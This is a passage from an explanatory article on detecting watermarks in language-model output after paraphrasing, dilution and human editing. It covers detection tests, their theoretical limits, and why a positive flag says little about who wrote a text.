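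The second paper mostly reports results for machine rewriting as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random human one. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or by Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, the AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for 600 tokens. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise, cutting texts of 600 tokens to about 300, which removed some of the evidence of the watermark.

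A detector with an AUC of 0.9 separates watermarked from unwatermarked texts fairly well, but it may still fail to identify a given watermarked text at a strict threshold. If watermarked scores followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, this AUC would correspond to an average score of 1.8. Only 1.4% of watermarked texts would then score above 4, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Real scores spread more widely, so the true share is probably higher.

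Under an unlucky key, human text can have a small excess of green tokens even without a watermark. A green share of 0.505 when γ = 0.5 means an ε of 0.01. The excess left by the student writers was about 25 times as large, so it is easy to distinguish from an excess caused by the key. A much fainter watermark trace in a very long document might not be as easy to distinguish.

### Passages pasted into human text

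Pasting watermarked text into a longer unwatermarked document leaves the watermarked words intact but dilutes them. If a share *w* of the resulting document is watermarked, its average score is *w* times that of a fully watermarked document of the same length. For example, a 900-token document scores only about 4.0 if its only watermarked text is a 200-token passage that scores 8.5 on its own.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested documents in which a quarter or a tenth of the tokens came from a watermarked model, inserted in one or more pieces. For 600-token documents with 150 watermarked tokens, their paper reports an AUC above 0.95 in the introduction but below 0.85 in the results section. The higher figure is more plausible for a strongly watermarked passage. If 60% of the watermarked tokens are green and γ = 0.25, the document's average score is about 5. An AUC of 0.85 would imply that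 only about 35% of the watermarked tokens were green.

When a tenth of a 1,000-token document was watermarked, the ordinary test performed poorly, and WinMax, which searches for the highest-scoring window, worked much better. WinMax also beat a classifier trained to recognise machine prose and a retrieval method in which the provider stores everything its model writes and looks for a match. Both of these methods did worse as the surrounding text diluted the passages they were meant to detect. That text was human-written in the classifier's test and another machine-written continuation of the same prompt in the retrieval test. Retrieval did as well as the watermark or better on machine paraphrases.

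More recent detectors are built for this situation. The one in *TextSeal* searches for several watermarked regions at once, and Sander and colleagues report confident detection after tenfold dilution, where tests on the whole document failed. The detector also gives more weight to tokens where a second language model rates several words as plausible, because predictable tokens add mostly noise.

### Tests designed for edited text

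Adding up scores is not always the best way to detect a weak watermark. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studies the Gumbel-max watermark and models an edited text as a mixture. Each position either keeps its watermark signal or has a score that follows the same distribution as in human text. The detector doesn't know which positions kept the signal or how much editing took place.

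The Tr-GoF test turns the score at each position into a p-value. It sets aside the most extreme values, which are unstable, and finds the threshold below which the number of p-values most exceeds the number expected in human text. The test can therefore detect a few strong signals even if the total score is unremarkable.

The theory describes ever longer texts in which the signal fades. In a text of *n* tokens, suppose a share *n*^(−*a*) of the signals survives editing, and the model gives a probability of only *n*^(−*b*) to all words other than its favourite. Li and colleagues prove the following:

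- Detection is possible in the limit if 2*a* + *b* < 1, and Tr-GoF achieves it without knowing *a* or *b*.
- No test works if 2*a* + *b* > 1.
- Tests that add up a fixed function of the scores work only if *a* + *b* < ½.

For example, *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.4 satisfy the first condition but not the last. At 10,000 tokens, these values mean that a tenth of the signals remain and the model's most likely word has a probability of 97.5%.

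In experiments with 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B, Tr-GoF's advantage over older tests was largest when the model's sampling was least random. At that setting, the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30% of unedited watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, while older tests missed about 60%. With more random sampling, the best older test did about as well as Tr-GoF.

The green-list watermark can't benefit much from this. Each token scores as either green or red, so the total green count already captures all the information in the set of scores. A better test has to use other information, such as the positions of the green tokens or an estimate of how predictable each token was.

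The same limitation makes it hard to measure how much of a text is watermarked. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that green-list scores don't determine the watermarked share, even in principle, when the detector doesn't know the model's word probabilities. If γ = 0.5 and 65% of the tokens are green, the whole text may carry a weak watermark, or half may be human-written and the other half may carry a stronger watermark, with 80% green tokens. Watermarks with continuous scores do allow an estimate under mild conditions.

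Finding the watermarked words is harder still. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, compare three goals for the Gumbel-max watermark: detecting that a text contains some surviving signal, identifying at least a few marked positions with almost no errors, and classifying every position correctly. They consider only methods that judge each position by its own score. Identifying a few positions is possible in fewer cases than detection, and classifying every position correctly is impossible under all the conditions they study, because many marked tokens have scores that are ordinary for human text.

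These theorems don't cover green lists, where a single token is even less informative. With γ = 0.5, finding that a token is green can at most double the odds that it carries the mark. A green-list detector can therefore identify a watermarked passage of reasonable length, but never an individual watermarked word.

### Editing and the false-positive guarantee

Editing makes watermarked text harder to detect, but it doesn't make human text more likely to be flagged. The guarantee for deduplicated text covers every fixed text that doesn't depend on the key, including a human essay heavily revised by its author, a friend or an unwatermarked model. Li and colleagues likewise point out that the false-positive rate of their own test doesn't depend on how people edit. On 5,000 human texts from C4, with a target of 1%, all the tests they compared had measured false-positive rates between 0.6% and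 1.4%.

Each draft that a student submits to a detector is another test, with another chance of a false positive. If the student revises in response to the scores, the later drafts depend on the key, and the proof no longer covers them.

Even when the test correctly rejects the null hypothesis, the result shows only that the watermark influenced some of the words. The test doesn't establish who wrote the text, which is what a school or an editor usually wants to know.

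### What a flag means for authorship

A long document can be flagged even if only a small share of its text is watermarked. The table shows how many watermarked tokens it takes to bring the average score to 4 when γ = 0.5 and 80% of the watermarked tokens are green.

| Length of document | Watermarked tokens | Share of document |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94 | 47% |
| 600 | 163 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 211 | 21% |
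| 5,000 | 471 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 667 | 7% |

A flagged report of 10,000 tokens may therefore be 93% human-written. A policy that allows up to 10% machine-written text in a legal brief, an example from Li and colleagues, can't be enforced with the z-score. Even a very high score doesn't show how much of the text is machine-written, because it may result from a long document, a strong bias or a large watermarked share.

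Quotation is the simplest case in which a detector correctly finds the watermark but the result is misleading about who wrote the text. A journalist who quotes a chatbot at length, or a student whose essay includes a machine-written exam question, has copied watermarked tokens into human work. The detector can exclude quotations if someone identifies them first.

A harder case is an essay whose writer asks a watermarked model to improve the English. The watermark is weak where the model copies the draft, because it has little choice of words, and stronger where it rewrites sentences. The essay can then score well above 4 even though the argument, the research and the first draft are the writer's own.

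The watermark was meant to protect non-native speakers, among others, and the green-list test doesn't penalise their style. However, it can flag them for using software to improve their English. That flag is statistically a true positive, but whether it is evidence of misconduct depends on what the rules allow.

Flagged text may also come from a model other than the provider's. Sander and colleagues show for their own watermark that a model trained on watermarked output inherits a detectable trace. Text from such a model doesn't satisfy the null hypothesis, even though the provider's model didn't write it, because the training data carried information about the key. The trace may be too faint to matter in a single essay, but it could be decisive in a large collection of documents from one source. If it raised the green share from 25% to 26%, for instance, the average score would reach 4 only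 after 30,000 tokens.

Marks can also be forged, so even an overwhelming z-score doesn't prove that the provider's model produced the text.

Other evidence can resolve some of these cases. A provider that keeps its model's outputs could search them for the flagged passage. This would distinguish a copied paragraph from a polished draft and might expose a forgery. Drafts and notes can show how a text developed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues doubt that detection is very useful in schools, because a false accusation is serious and a correct one does very little for a student's learning.
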